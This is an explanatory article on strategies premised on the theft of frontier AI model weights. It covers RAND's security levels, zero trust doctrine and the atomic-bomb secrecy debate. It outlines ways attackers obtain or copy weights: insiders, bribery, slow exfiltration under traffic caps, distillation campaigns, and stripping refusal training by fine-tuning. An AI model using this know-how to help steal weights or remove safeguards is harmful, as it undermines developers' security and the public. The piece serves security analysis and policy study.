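# Strategies that assume frontier AI weights will be stolen

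## What it means to assume that frontier weights will be stolen

The theft assumption is the premise that at least one capable state will obtain a copy of a frontier AI model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its day. Many people who study AI security doubt that any developer can keep weights from a top-tier intelligence service. Those who accept the premise have drawn very different conclusions from it, from halting the most dangerous training runs to speeding them up under military guard. Some versions of the premise are stronger than others, and a plan that makes sense under one may make little sense under another.

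### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

To run a language model, software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce a score for every token that might come next. The weights are the numbers that these layers multiply by and add. They start random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the model's predictions fit the training data. The developer then saves them to disk, where a frontier model's weights take up terabytes.

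Nearly all of a frontier model's cost goes into producing its weights. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND (2024) cite training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs chips to run the model and the architecture, which is the plan of how the layers fit together. Nevo and colleagues put the cost of running models of that time below half a cent per thousand tokens. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it contains little information and many employees must know it. An attacker might also be able to work it out from the weights.

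Most of the controls on a commercial model are separate from its weights. The developer runs the model on servers it controls, checks who the customers are, screens requests and answers with filtering programs, and keeps logs. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of Anthropic's 2026 models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, have identical weights. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking ability, and offers Fable 5 more widely behind a broader set of filters. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, which builds some restraint into the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can undo it with further training.

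The developer also cannot shut down a stolen copy of its weights. It can cancel a stolen API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model, because every request has to pass through its servers. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get such a key, which gave access to a restricted model, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. According to the same commentary, Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and the contractors never reached the weights. A copy of the weights would run on the thief's machines, outside the developer's control. The developer may not notice the theft, since it still has the original, and the thief can make more copies for almost nothing.

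### RAND's security levels

The usual standard for judging how well a developer guards its weights comes from the same RAND study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways of obtaining weights. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or attacking outdated software. Others are methods associated with spy services, such as bribery, extortion, placing an agent among the job candidates, tampering with equipment before it arrives, and reading signals that leak from hardware. The list also includes armed break-ins.

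The study sorts attackers into five classes by their means and sets a security level, SL1 to SL5, against each. SL1 protects against amateurs, SL3 against criminal syndicates, SL4 against the ordinary operations of the leading state services, and SL5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND describes an attacker in the top class as about 1,000 experts working for years, with up to $1 billion to spend on the one operation. That sum is more than a quarter of the $3.7 billion that, by RAND's account, the US Department of Defense set aside for cyber operations in 2020. Nevo and colleagues accept that even the most advanced states mount such efforts infrequently. The assumption that weights will be stolen therefore depends on judging both that attackers have the skill and that frontier weights are, or soon will be, among the few targets worth such an effort.

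These estimates are expert opinions, not measurements. The interviewees largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do, but agreed much less about states, which are the attackers that matter here. Nevo and colleagues suspect that if their estimates are wrong, they are too low, because many of their national-security interviewees said that the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

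The latest assessment, from December 2026, places the leading developers well below the top of this scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that both companies are at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. Anthropic objects that RAND carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's own August risk report says its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets the bar of protecting against them. A former member of Anthropic's security team recalls in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that in 2022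 the team consisted of two people working part time.

### Four versions of the premise

The boldest version of this assumption is that the theft has already happened. In March 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen drew attention by saying he assumed the American AI labs were fully penetrated, and he likened their security to Swiss cheese. Fortune (2024) reported his remarks against the background of the Manhattan Project, whose atomic bomb secrets Soviet spies stole from Los Alamos. Andreessen based his assumption on how weak the labs' defences looked, not on evidence of an intruder. Even if the labs have been penetrated, their weights may not have been stolen. Someone who can read a lab's code and email still has to move terabytes out of the building to take the weights, and limits on outgoing traffic are among the controls that Anthropic lists.

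Even if Andreessen was right about 2024, that would settle little about later models. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner treats the possible loss of GPT-4 as unimportant. He is concerned with whether the labs can protect the far more powerful systems they expect to build.

Other people claim only that theft is certain to happen eventually, because attackers can try repeatedly. RAND's feasibility scores refer to a single operation, and Nevo and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For illustration, if *p* is 10%, attackers have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and an 88% chance in twenty.

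Real attempts are not independent, though. A defence that stops one team may stop the next for the same reason, and the developer can improve its security in between. Anthropic nevertheless expects weights to get harder to protect, partly because new computing sites of uneven security keep coming online and partly because it thinks model capability is improving faster than defences are maturing. A more serious problem with "certain in time" is that it gives no date. The claim matters for strategy only if the theft happens while the model is still near the frontier, because a model that a rival obtains five years late would be obsolete.

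Planners usually need to assume only that theft is likely, and the consequences of being wrong matter as much as the odds. Someone who puts the chance of theft at one in five might still insist on an easy precaution against a catastrophe, but might reasonably refuse a drastic one, such as giving up the model altogether. The assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic fairly directly support the assumption that theft is likely, but they are evidence about how well the weights are protected and leave open how often anyone tries to steal them.

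The minimal version of the assumption is that nobody can rule out theft. Anthropic has conceded this about state attackers, and it is hard to see how a developer at SL3 could deny it. But the same is true of almost any secret worth stealing, so on its own it justifies an emergency plan, not the reorganisation of an industry.

### One thief or many

The likelihood of a first theft is a separate question from how many actors end up with a copy. Evidence that China could steal a model's weights, for example, is not enough to show that terrorists will have them. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep the theft secret, since publicity would expose its methods and might help its competitors get the model. Other governments can also bargain with that state or threaten it, because it can be identified and has something to lose. Once the weights are circulating on the internet, criminals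 and small groups can run the model if they can find the chips, and there is nobody to negotiate with.

One stolen copy can still become many. The agency that stole the weights has to protect them from theft, and RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and suffered severe breaches anyway. A government might also share the weights with its own companies, or publish them to spoil a competitor's advantage. There is little evidence on how likely any of these outcomes is, so a plan that depends on the copy staying in one place, or on it spreading everywhere, needs a separate argument for that assumption.

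### Distillation and open release

A model's capabilities can also be copied without stealing its weights. In distillation, someone trains a model on another model's outputs. For the purposes of its own defences, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and gets a real improvement from them on tests in areas such as coding, hacking and biology. The result is a different model with part of the original's ability. The attacker must keep sending requests through the developer's service during the campaign, and the developer can look for them there. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes because it covers the mimicry of weights as well as their theft, and officials describe both as stealing. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from American models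 through distillation, as eSecurity Planet reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Anthropic expects that stealing model weights will become more attractive as developers make distillation and anonymous access harder.

The developer of an open-weight model chooses to publish the file for anyone to download and, like a victim of theft, can't take it back. Nevo and colleagues leave such models out of their study, reasoning that there is no value in guarding one copy of something public. The consequences of an open release are more like those of a theft that ends with everyone having the weights than those of a theft by one secretive state, except that the developer knows that the release happened and when.

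### What the public record contains

As of early December 2026, no government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. RAND counts one certain and one debatable case of a leading model leaking beyond recovery, and cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Those reports concern public leaks. They show that the loss is permanent, but they are weak evidence about what an intelligence service can do against a lab that is trying to stop it.

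The lack of a confirmed case is also weak evidence. According to Nevo and colleagues, most intrusions by the most capable attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) about a security official at one lab who was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's own had appeared in China. The story is third-hand, since it comes from an insider describing a conversation between two other people. The Gladstone team was puzzled that a lab would expect thieves to reveal what they had taken. The official's inference was poor, because a state that wanted a model for intelligence work would have no reason to enter it in a public ranking.

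Treating the silence as a sign of successful theft would be just as poor an inference. Anyone who believes the weights have already been stolen needs positive grounds, and so far the grounds given publicly have been the state of the defences.

### The strategies built on the premise

Some people conclude that a developer should not train a model it cannot secure. Others, including Aschenbrenner, want a government-run project because they think only a state working under the secrecy rules of a defence programme could keep the weights from being stolen. If theft means that no country can hold a lead for long, rival states have a reason to agree on limits or to deter each other from pressing ahead. Society can also prepare as if the capability had already spread, by strengthening whatever an attacker with the model would target. Engineers can try to build theft-robust safeguards, which still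 limit the harm when a thief is running the model.

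## The assume-breach doctrine in cybersecurity and its limits for model weights

Computer security specialists have long followed a doctrine called "assume breach". They design and run a network as if an intruder were already inside it, so that one stolen password or infected laptop does not expose everything the organisation has. Strategies that assume frontier AI weights will be stolen start from a similar premise, but they can use less of the doctrine, because much of its value comes from what a defender can do after discovering an intruder. Most of those options are no longer available once the weights have been stolen.

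### From the perimeter to zero trust

*The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) traces the older approach to the 1990s, when companies understood security as guarding the boundary of a private network. A firewall filtered traffic from the internet, and people and machines behind it could reach most of the network. The boundary became harder to find as staff began working remotely on their own devices and companies moved data onto other firms' servers. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the standard American reference on the subject, issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-207, adds that an attacker who gets past the boundary can move from machine to machine unhindered.

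Senior security staff at large corporations founded the Jericho Forum in 2003 to campaign against relying on the network boundary. In its 2007 "commandments", the Forum accepted that firewalls might still provide basic protection, but argued that individual systems and data would have to be able to protect themselves.

John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the alternative "zero trust". Kindervag (2010), in *No More Chewy Centers*, compared the usual corporate network to an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft centre. His main example was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. Cummings's job gave him access to client passwords, so a strong boundary could not stop him. He sold credit reports to a criminal group for $60 each. He left the job in 2000, but the downloads went on until 2002, by which time the group had stolen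 about 30,000 identities. The credit bureaus never noticed the fraud. One of their customers, Ford Motor Credit, discovered it from its bills and from consumers' complaints.

American intelligence officials were saying similar things in public. In December 2010 Debora Plunkett, who headed the branch of the National Security Agency (NSA) that protects the government's most sensitive networks, told a forum that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", Fox News reported. She expected the most sophisticated intruders to go unnoticed. Mike McConnell, who ran the NSA in the 1990s, told the same forum that an outside inspection had found no major computer system free of intruders. McConnell had a commercial interest in the subject, since he then led the intelligence business of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. The technology journalist Wayne Rash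 (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, called Plunkett's statement no great revelation, since good security already assumed that breaches would happen.

Microsoft dates its "Assume Breach" strategy to 2009. Its *Red Teaming* (2014) described the practice to customers, most of whom, by the company's account, had been unaware of it. NIST published its zero trust standard in August 2020, and Executive Order 14028 later required federal agencies to adopt zero trust. Adoption is a large undertaking. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) counts 152 activities in the US defence department's strategy.

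Zero trust is the network design that follows from the assume-breach premise. It gives no user, device or program access merely for being inside the network. NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) states the premise as the assumption that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred". A breach in this sense is only an intruder's presence in the network, so the premise differs from the boldest versions of the theft assumption despite the similar wording. The doctrine's early steps are meant to stop an intrusion from becoming a theft.

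### How a company survives the loss of its passwords

Suppose an online shop keeps login details for two million customers, and an attacker takes over a marketing employee's laptop with a malicious email attachment. On an old-style network, the attacker might go straight from the laptop to the customer database. A shop that follows the doctrine puts several obstacles between the two.

A company that assumes attackers will get in might divide its network so that the marketing department's machines have no route to the database. An attacker who breaks into one of those machines then has to find an employee whose machine can reach the database. Rose and colleagues explain the idea behind zero trust with an airport, where passengers pass one security check and then mingle freely in the boarding area. Zero trust moves the checkpoints as close as possible to each thing worth protecting, which shrinks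 the area where an intruder can move freely.

The shop has also given every account only the access its work requires. The program that handles logins can check one customer's password at a time but cannot export the whole table. Only the backup account can export it, and two engineers use that account. The attacker tricks one of them into revealing the backup account's password.

Even then the attacker may fail, because the shop verifies every request. Its access software checks the device as well as the user, and can also consider the time, the location and the account's past activity. In an NSA example, an attacker has a real employee's password but an unfamiliar device, so the system denies access and logs the attempt. A persistent attacker might take over the engineer's own laptop, and then the request would come from the right account on the right machine. Rose and colleagues concede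 that someone with a human-resources employee's credentials and computer may still be able to get into the employee database.

The attacker copies the table at three in the morning. Monitoring software flags the export as unusual for that account, but by the time anyone looks, the file is gone. The shop's security staff now have to find out how far the intruder got and contain the damage. They disable the backup account, disconnect the laptop and end every open session. Microsoft has its own defenders rehearse this work against a "red team" of employees who attack live systems without warning the engineers. The defenders gather evidence, judge which alarms deserve attention, establish the extent of the breach, plan how to contain or evict the intruder, and carry out the plan.

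The shop then replaces what the attacker took by cancelling all two million passwords and making customers choose new ones. It has some time to do this because it stored the passwords in scrambled form, using a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The attacker has to guess passwords and scramble each guess to see whether it matches. After the reset, even a correctly guessed password no longer works at the shop. The staff also rebuild the affected machines from clean copies and close the route that the attacker used.

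The reset works because a stolen password is useful only while the shop's server accepts it, and the shop still controls the server. But even in this case, which suits the doctrine well, the attacker permanently keeps the names, email addresses, and any passwords that customers also use on other sites. The shop can do little about those except warn people.

### The same steps applied to weights

If the database holds the weights of a frontier model instead of passwords, the early steps still apply. A developer can keep the weights on a separate part of its network and let most researchers use the model without being able to read the file. It can also require a second employee to approve any request to copy the weights. But some access has to remain, because the machines that run the model for customers must load the weights, and engineers must maintain those machines.

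Attackers will target the accounts that have this access. Rose and colleagues warn that stored access policies can show an intruder which accounts are most valuable, and that someone who compromises the software that grants access could open restricted resources. These access controls may be serious obstacles for a criminal gang, but an intelligence service with years to spend on one operation can study them and wait for a mistake.

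The size of frontier weights helps the defender. A table of two million passwords might take up a few hundred megabytes and leave in seconds, but frontier weights take up terabytes. Sending 2 terabytes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes more than 18 days, which gives security staff more time to notice it. If they cut the connection partway through, the attacker may have little of use, since each layer of a model works on the output of the layer before. The developer can also block outgoing connections by default. According to NSA, a trusted program that an attacker has tampered with would probably fail to contact its controllers on such a network.

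A patient attacker can get around a cap. Kindervag described intruders who collect data "low and slow" over weeks, months or years. Sending 2 terabytes over six months takes only about 1 megabit per second, which may be hard to pick out from ordinary traffic. If a state then runs the stolen model in secret, the developer can't count on an outsider noticing, as Ford did in the Cummings case.

Once an attacker has a complete copy of the weights, later response steps such as disabling accounts and disconnecting machines no longer affect that copy. Unlike a stolen password, a stolen model does not depend on the victim's server, so the developer cannot disable it. These steps are still worth taking because they protect the developer's remaining assets, including its next model.

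Encryption protects the weights from a thief who takes only the encrypted file, which is useless without the key. Changing the key re-encrypts only the developer's copy, so a thief who has the old file and the old key can still use the weights. A thief who copied the weights from a machine that had already decrypted them needs no key. Training a replacement model doesn't help either, because the stolen one still works as well as before.

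Other secrets have the same property. When Plunkett spoke in 2010, WikiLeaks had begun publishing a cache of 250,000 American diplomatic cables, some of which gave details of overseas installations that officials considered vital to national security. The government could not make those details secret again, though it could still try to protect the installations.

### Planning for a loss that nobody can reverse

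If recovery from a theft is impossible, a defender has to plan around three other questions: what should exist that could be stolen, what a stolen copy can do, and how much harm the world can withstand.

A developer can't lose the weights of a model it never trains, just as a shop can't lose card numbers it never stores. Zero trust offers little guidance on whether to create something so valuable in the first place. Under NSA's guidance, an organisation takes its mission as given and starts by identifying the data and services critical to it, then secures those, and then the paths to them. This is reasonable for most companies, since a shop without customer records can't do much business. But when a developer is deciding whether to train a more dangerous model, the mission itself may be in dispute.

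Security specialists have proposed ways to limit what someone can do with a copy of data. The Jericho Forum wanted access to depend on the data's own security attributes, which could travel with it, and proposed that access rights expire. The NSA likewise suggests digital rights management, software that restricts what a user can do with a file after opening it. These measures depend on the machine enforcing the restrictions. A thief who has the weights in usable form can run them with software that doesn't enforce the restrictions, so any limit on a stolen copy would have to survive the thief's attempts to remove it.

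The world's ability to withstand a theft depends largely on people outside the company that lost the file. The shop's customers are safer if they use a different password on every site, and their banks are safer if a card number alone is not enough to make a payment. A stolen model might likewise help someone attack hospitals, power companies or widely used software, none of which the developer runs. Rose and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. The assume-breach doctrine covers how one organisation arranges its own systems, but preparing for stolen weights would also require action by governments and many other organisations.

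### What the doctrine asks of prevention

Organisations that assume breach can still defend their network boundary, though the phrase may suggest otherwise. Rose and colleagues observe that many definitions of zero trust stress removing boundary defences, but they expect most organisations to run zero trust alongside those defences for an indefinite period, partly because replacing an existing network takes so long.

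Official advice is to keep the outer defences and add to them. Tom Shinder, a program manager for Microsoft's cloud security, writes that companies should continue what they have done for decades to keep attackers out. In *Lessons Learned*, he also recommends planning for containment, because prevention will sometimes fail. Microsoft (2019) describes layering its controls so that when one fails, others compensate. NSA's 2026 primer likewise presents zero trust as augmenting perimeter security. But NSA warned in 2021 that administrators may tire of denying access by default and always acting as though a breach were under way, and that the benefits fade if they let the practice slip.

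The case for keeping outer defenses is stronger for weights than for passwords. A company that stores passwords might reasonably spend less on keeping attackers out if resetting the passwords will undo most of the harm. A developer cannot reset stolen weights, so its own security can do little once they have been copied. Even a developer that expects a top-tier state attacker to eventually steal its weights can still delay the theft and keep out the many attackers with fewer resources.

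## The atomic scientists' "no secret" argument and the plans for international control

In 1945 and 1946 many of the scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb argued that the United States would soon lose its monopoly, however well it guarded its secrets. Like the people who now expect frontier weights to be stolen, they expected an exclusive capability to be lost and asked what policy should follow. Their case is useful because the outcome is known. Their forecasts can be checked against the first Soviet test in 1949, and governments negotiated over the plan that grew out of their argument.

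### Why the bomb could not stay secret

The argument took shape at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, a branch of the Manhattan Project. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), work there had slowed by June 1945 while Los Alamos raced to finish the bomb, and the Chicago scientists had begun to think about the future. The physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven that included Leo Szilard, one of the first to advocate building the weapon. They finished their paper on 11 June, five weeks before the first test.

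*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) called the fundamental facts of the physics common knowledge. The report said that British scientists knew almost everything except certain engineering processes, and that Russian scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years, even if the United States tried to hide them. Secrecy would also become harder in peacetime, when the project's staff would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems.

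In June 1945, one large secret remained: whether a bomb would work. Franck and colleagues pointed out that as long as the United States kept quiet, other countries could only guess that it would when they entered the race. Once the United States revealed the weapon, they argued, the race would be on by the next morning. They expected rivals to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to catch up fully if American work continued.

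They also considered two ways the United States might stay ahead without secrecy. It could try to control the world's uranium supply, but they thought the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the earth's land, would very likely find uranium of its own. It could also build more and better bombs, but a larger stockpile would not prevent a surprise attack, and a rival who feared falling behind might be more tempted to strike first.

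That left an international agreement, which the committee insisted would need real controls because no country could stake its existence on another's signature. An international board might ration uranium ore or keep account of every pound mined. The only other protection the committee could think of was to scatter America's cities and industries so thinly that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking.

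The public heard the argument the next year in *One World or None*, a one-dollar paperback produced by the newly founded Federation of American Scientists. The book sold 100,000 copies. Its contributors held that any technically advanced nation could repeat the American work and that no defence would ever be adequate, as the Federation's *Revisiting One World or None* (2007) recounts.

The physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe wrote the chapter on how soon other countries could have the bomb. They considered Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland, and looked at each country's incentives, scientific talent, technical ability, starting point and access to uranium. According to the historian Michael Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, they estimated five years, or about 1951. The reviewer for Time's *Science* section concluded from the chapter that almost any industrial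 nation could build the bomb and would not need to steal anything, because there was no essential secret.

Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck committee's paper, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945 to keep making the case. From June 1947 its cover carried a clock with the hands close to midnight.

### A design that made cheating visible

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, did most to shape the result, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

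Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first considered and unanimously rejected the obvious plan, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. Making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs are largely the same process, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owners intended. A single uranium separation plant might need 300 inspectors. Few good scientists would want to spend their careers looking for bad faith, and inspectors who did no research would not recognise a factory that used a principle unknown to them. Countries that suspected each other would also have a strong motive to cheat.

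The consultants based their plan on the fact that bomb-making depends on uranium, the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. They admitted that control would be vastly harder if bombs could be made from clay or iron. They classed three activities as dangerous: supplying the raw material, turning it into bomb-grade plutonium or uranium-235, and making the weapon. A new Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would carry out all of these itself. It would own or lease the mines, run the refineries and the large plants, and do all the research on atomic explosives.

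Countries could still use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. Later they could operate power stations on leased fuel, which the Authority would first "denature" by mixing in isotopes that made it useless for bombs by any known method. The consultants estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one such station might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

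Under this scheme, inspectors would not have to judge motives, because no country would be allowed to mine uranium and any national mine would be a violation, whatever the ore was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that a government that wanted bombs quickly would have to seize the plants on its own soil. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the consultants' text became known, described such a seizure as a clear signal of warlike intent, which would leave other countries able to respond, alone or together. The plan could not make bombs impossible, but it was meant to give other countries time to act before a government had them.

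### What Baruch changed, and why the plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch opened *The Baruch Plan* (1946) by telling the delegates that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead". He kept the idea of an international authority, but he wanted governments to agree in advance on penalties for violations, and he wanted the great powers to give up their Security Council veto over those penalties. The consultants had relied on warning and left other governments to decide what to do about an offender.

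Baruch also settled when the United States would give up its bombs, which Acheson's committee had deliberately left open. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable home from the Australian foreign minister, reported that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working and the punishments were in place.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded within a week by proposing to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The American ambassador in Moscow described the proposal in a telegram to Washington (Smith, 1946). Only the United States had any stocks, so it would have had to give up its advantage before it knew whether the controls worked. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have had to accept the controls while the Americans still had their bombs.

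On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report that included Baruch's ban on the veto, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, Kihss (1946) reported that Gromyko considered the ban a violation of the UN Charter and would probably oppose it in the Security Council. The vote was of little use without the Soviet Union, the country the plan most needed to bind, and no treaty followed. In a statement to the United Nations on why the talks had failed, the Soviet delegation stressed that the commission was supposed to prohibit atomic weapons as well as control atomic energy.

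A softer proposal than Baruch's might also have failed, even though the veto became the main point of dispute. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible, or even desirable.

### The forecasts and the Soviet test

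The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most of the forecasts below come from Gordin's account, but the chemist Irving Langmuir's comes from Time, which reported it after he visited the Soviet Union.

| Forecaster | When | Time other countries or the Soviet Union would need | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3 to 4 years to overcome the head start | 1948–49 |
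| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if working in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Seitz and Bethe | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Langmuir | 1946 | Perhaps 3 years | 1949 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 |

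Seitz and Bethe's forecast was about two years too late, and Groves's Senate estimate was off by more than a decade. When President Truman announced the Soviet test, the chemist Harold Urey told Time, "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right."

Groves knew more about the bomb than any of the others, and his estimate drew on consultations with the industrialists who built the American plants. One of them, named Rafferty, thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a comparable separation plant, including five just to develop the filter it depended on, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Groves also knew that a secret American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets generally gave longer estimates. The physicists thought the physics was the hard part, and they knew Soviet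 scientists could do it, while Groves thought the hard part was the industry.

Groves was largely right about the obstacles. By Gordin's account, a shortage of uranium and a ruined economy slowed the Soviet project more than anything else, but the forecasters had not allowed for Stalin's willingness to force the whole economy towards the bomb at the expense of a poor population. The physicists' forecast was therefore closer partly by luck. Espionage also brought the date forward, by about two years according to some estimates that the Federation of American Scientists cites, so without it the Soviets might have succeeded in about 1951, when Seitz and Bethe expected.

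### A good forecast and a failed policy

The scientists were about right that the monopoly would be short, but the policy they drew from this prediction failed. A country cannot base its long-term security on a monopoly that will soon end, though that doesn't mean its rival will agree to share control. The rival has to want an agreement, and the two sides have to find terms both can accept before the race has gone too far.

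Franck and colleagues assumed that the rival would want an agreement, and wrote that only a lack of trust could prevent one. *One World or None* made a similar mistake. According to the Federation of American Scientists, none of its contributors foresaw that the world would divide into two hostile camps, although there were early signs of it.

A short monopoly also weakened the American bargaining position, because a government that expects to have its own bomb in a few years has less reason to accept limits in exchange for a share of someone else's. The order of steps in the consultants' plan made the offer worse. The Authority would first take control of raw materials, so foreign geologists would have been surveying Soviet territory while the American plants and bombs were still in the United States. The consultants reassured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable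 position if the plan broke down during the transition, which Soviet leaders could read as a reason to refuse.

The scientists may also have been too sure that the alternative to international control was disaster. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that they expected nuclear deterrence to be much less reliable than it seems to have been in the Cold War. Four decades without a nuclear war is some evidence against their view, though a dangerous arrangement can also last that long by luck.

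Franck and colleagues believed that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, but they recommended openness only if an international agreement was likely. If it was unlikely, they favored more secrecy and thought the country should avoid even demonstrating the bomb, to delay the arms race and increase its lead. They expected the next stage of production to provide a substantial stockpile in five or six years.

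The American lead in atomic weapons became less valuable as both arsenals grew. Oppenheimer's "Atomic Weapons and American Policy", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1953, called it small comfort that the Soviet Union was about four years behind.

### Discovery and copying

The main difference from the AI case is that the atomic scientists, including Seitz and Bethe, expected other countries to develop the bomb independently, without stealing anything. The argument about frontier weights assumes that someone will copy an existing model, so some of its conclusions are different.

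A country needed more than information to build a bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts the United States would have to disclose at the start of negotiations might shorten a five-year effort by up to a year. Groves claimed in 1948 that the Soviets would have needed more than a decade even if America had sent them complete blueprints on the day Japan was defeated. He was wrong about the decade, but a country with the blueprints still had to find uranium and build a new industry.

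Weights are more like the finished bomb than the blueprint. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares their theft to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. This understates the loss in one respect, because a bomb explodes once and a model can run any number of times. But it also overstates the loss, because the thief still needs chips, and the weights do not come with the methods that produced them. Aschenbrenner wants to protect those methods too, which he calls algorithmic secrets. They are closer to what the atomic scientists had in mind, since people can carry them in their heads and a rival's researchers might find them independently.

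Copying a model is also much faster than building a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. A state that steals a model may be able to use it within days, if it has the chips ready, and can steal later ones too. The Soviet programme had to solve its own industrial problems, but a thief's progress depends largely on how fast the victim improves its models and how poorly it protects them.

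For the same reason, good security could achieve more for weights than it could for the bomb. Guarding something that rivals can discover on their own only delays them until they do, but effective security can block their quickest route if that route is copying. Someone can therefore agree with the atomic scientists about the bomb and still think that protecting weights is very valuable. How valuable depends on how soon the rival could train an equally good model itself. If that would take six months, perfect security preserves a six-month lead.

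The consultants' warning system would not catch a theft of weights either. It relied on spotting the mines and large plants needed to build a bomb, which are hard to hide, but copying a file requires neither. The closest AI equivalent of uranium is advanced chips, which some current proposals for AI agreements would track. Counting chips might reveal a very large training run, but a thief does not need one and could run the stolen model on chips that a country holds for ordinary purposes.

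### How AI writers use the precedent

Aschenbrenner uses atomic history to argue for more secrecy. In 1939 and 1940, Szilard urged physicists to stop publishing their fission results, and most of them resisted. Enrico Fermi lost his temper at the idea but eventually agreed to withhold measurements suggesting that graphite could work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. Because no correct figure had been published, the German project turned to heavy water, a mistake Aschenbrenner believes doomed it. He concludes that AI developers should lock down their secrets at once, and he warns against fatalism, since their security only has to stay ahead of the effort China is actually making.

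If he is right about graphite, the episode shows that secrecy can be decisive against one rival for a few years, which was long enough because the war ended. This is consistent with what the Franck committee wrote in 1945. Szilard pressed for secrecy when Germany might get the bomb first, and for international control once Germany was beaten.

*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, uses Los Alamos as a starting point for how to protect AI. The government built a town that appeared on no map, monitored its residents' communications and forbade them to discuss their work at home. The commentary concludes that an AI project would need even stronger protection, some of it not yet invented. Nevo, of the RAND study, adds in the commentary that the strictest rules need to apply only to the small groups who work directly with frontier weights. Soviet agents got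 into Los Alamos despite its security, which makes it an awkward model for keeping out a top-tier state attacker.

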